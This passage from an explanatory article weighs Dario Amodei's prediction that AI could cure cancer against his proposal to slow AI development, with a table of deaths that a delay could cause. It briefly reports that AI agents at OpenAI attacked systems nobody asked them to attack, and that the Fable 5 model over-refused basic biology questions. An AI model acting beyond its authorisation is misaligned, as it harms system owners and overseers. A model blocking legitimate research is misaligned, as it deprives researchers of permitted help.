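Amodei and Anthropic benefit if investors believe the prediction. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that using it to sell shares reeked "of desperation". But investors paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had originally proposed. They also had other reasons to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the share price came from hopes of curing disease. Anthropic's revenue, for example, had grown 14-fold to more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash*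 (2026).

Amodei's belief can't have originated with the share sale, since he published the full argument in an essay two years earlier. But Anthropic needed investors then too, and Amazon invested another $4 billion the month after the essay appeared. The clearest sign of a commercial motive is that the prediction he gave investors, a single sentence, left out the many doubts in his long public essay.

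Several critics compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, who said her company could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked how Holmes saying that Theranos "can" test blood differed from Amodei saying that AI "can" cure cancer, if both meant that it might one day be possible.

The main difference is that Holmes said her machine already worked. It could perform only about a dozen tests, and Theranos secretly ran most of the others on other manufacturers' equipment. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Amodei was making a prediction, which is not fraud if he believes it, even if it turns out to be wrong. He had also said publicly in August that AI companies had not yet kept their big promises.

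American law makes a similar distinction. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in the documents for a share sale is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

The comparison with Theranos is therefore more useful as a warning about omissions. The sentence in the video omits both the essay's condition that powerful AI must arrive first and its warning about errors. Theranos is also a fair comparison for claims about what Anthropic's products do today, such as how much time they save in writing trial reports. Customers can check that claim now, and Enveda's experience makes large time savings on paperwork plausible.

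### Whether the sick can afford a slower pace

The philosopher Megan Fritts accused Amodei and his peers of preaching doom and miracle cures at the same time. Amodei does believe in both and sees no contradiction. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), opens by repeating his promise of cures. He adds that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argues that companies must increase AI's capabilities more slowly.

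He gives two reasons. AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which could make it advance faster than people can learn to control it. In an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time to make it safer.

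In November he proposed laws to this end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because of the benefits of AI and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

Under Amodei's January estimate of when powerful AI will arrive, the results predicted in his 2024 essay would come in 2032–2038. A delay of one to two years would move them to 2033–2040. He did not extend his forecast in September, though a range of 5 to 10 years allows for some delay. He may also expect even a slower pace to match the one he originally had in mind, because he thinks AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026.

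Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei about the pace of AI development. At the San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call to slow down, Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) argues that AI is already helping doctors to treat patients, and that patients shouldn't have to wait because of speculation about what might happen.

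If Amodei is right about cures, delaying AI would lead to many more deaths. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week worldwide, or about 9.8 million a year. A one-year delay would postpone the whole fall in deaths by a year, so the additional deaths would equal the number of lives AI would eventually save in one year. The table shows this calculation for three possible effects of AI, assuming that cancer deaths would otherwise stay at today's level.

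| Share of cancer deaths that AI eventually prevents | Extra deaths from a 90-day delay | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.3 million | 9.3 million |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 4.9 million |
| 10% | 240,000 | 1.0 million |

People who believe Amodei's prediction have more reason to oppose his proposed slowdown than people who expect only a few better drugs, because they would expect the delay to harm patients much more.

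Pierson would like AI development to slow down, although she has more reason than most people to want a cure soon. Amodei was once her mentor. They met at Stanford when she was 20 and had just learned that she carried a mutation that greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, got breast cancer at 45. Pierson had her ovaries removed at 35, a few weeks before her essay appeared in The Atlantic.

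Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it. She also thinks society is not ready for AI, which will affect much more than medicine, so she is willing to wait a little longer if that helps ensure that "we do not lose the things that make cancer worth curing".

People with personal experience of these diseases draw different conclusions. Amodei says his father's death makes him feel the urgency of finding cures. Emilia Javorsky says in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that she lost her father to cancer more than a decade ago. She reviewed the medical literature to see how much progress researchers had made since then, and she thinks it is a mistake to wait for a superintelligence to cure the disease. Pierson can accept the risk of waiting on her own behalf, but not on behalf of a patient who is dying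 now.

Whether a delay is worth the lives lost depends on how much it reduces the risk of an AI disaster. In the worst case, such a disaster would kill everyone, about 8.3 billion people. Even if a year's delay led to 9.3 million deaths, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of that worst case by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death from any cause, roughly 60 million a year, the threshold would still be only about 0.7 points.

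By this calculation, waiting is better only if extinction is a real possibility and a year of safety work would make it less likely. Amodei thinks the extra time would help greatly, but nobody can measure by how much, so Newton's complaint about speculation has some merit. A slowdown would also achieve less if companies in other countries ignored it. And many AI disasters would kill far fewer people than extinction would. Amodei fears one within 6 to 12 months, a takeover of the internet that might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that were the only danger, avoiding it would not justify losing millions of lives.

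Moving too quickly can also hold up medical research. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, it blocked most basic questions about biology because it feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons. Pierson notes that this made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than weaker, older models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Better safeguards before the release might have given cancer researchers a stronger tool sooner. Amodei made a related argument to investors, that the company that manages the risks well will have society's permission to deliver the benefits.

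His proposals would have little effect on the patients Newton is most worried about. Doctors could keep using the AI they have, and drugs already in trials would progress at the same pace. Pierson argues that scientists have yet to take full advantage of existing systems such as AlphaFold, and they could keep finding uses for them during a slowdown. A delay would mostly harm people who fall ill in the 2030s and need a treatment that only a more capable AI could have found in time.
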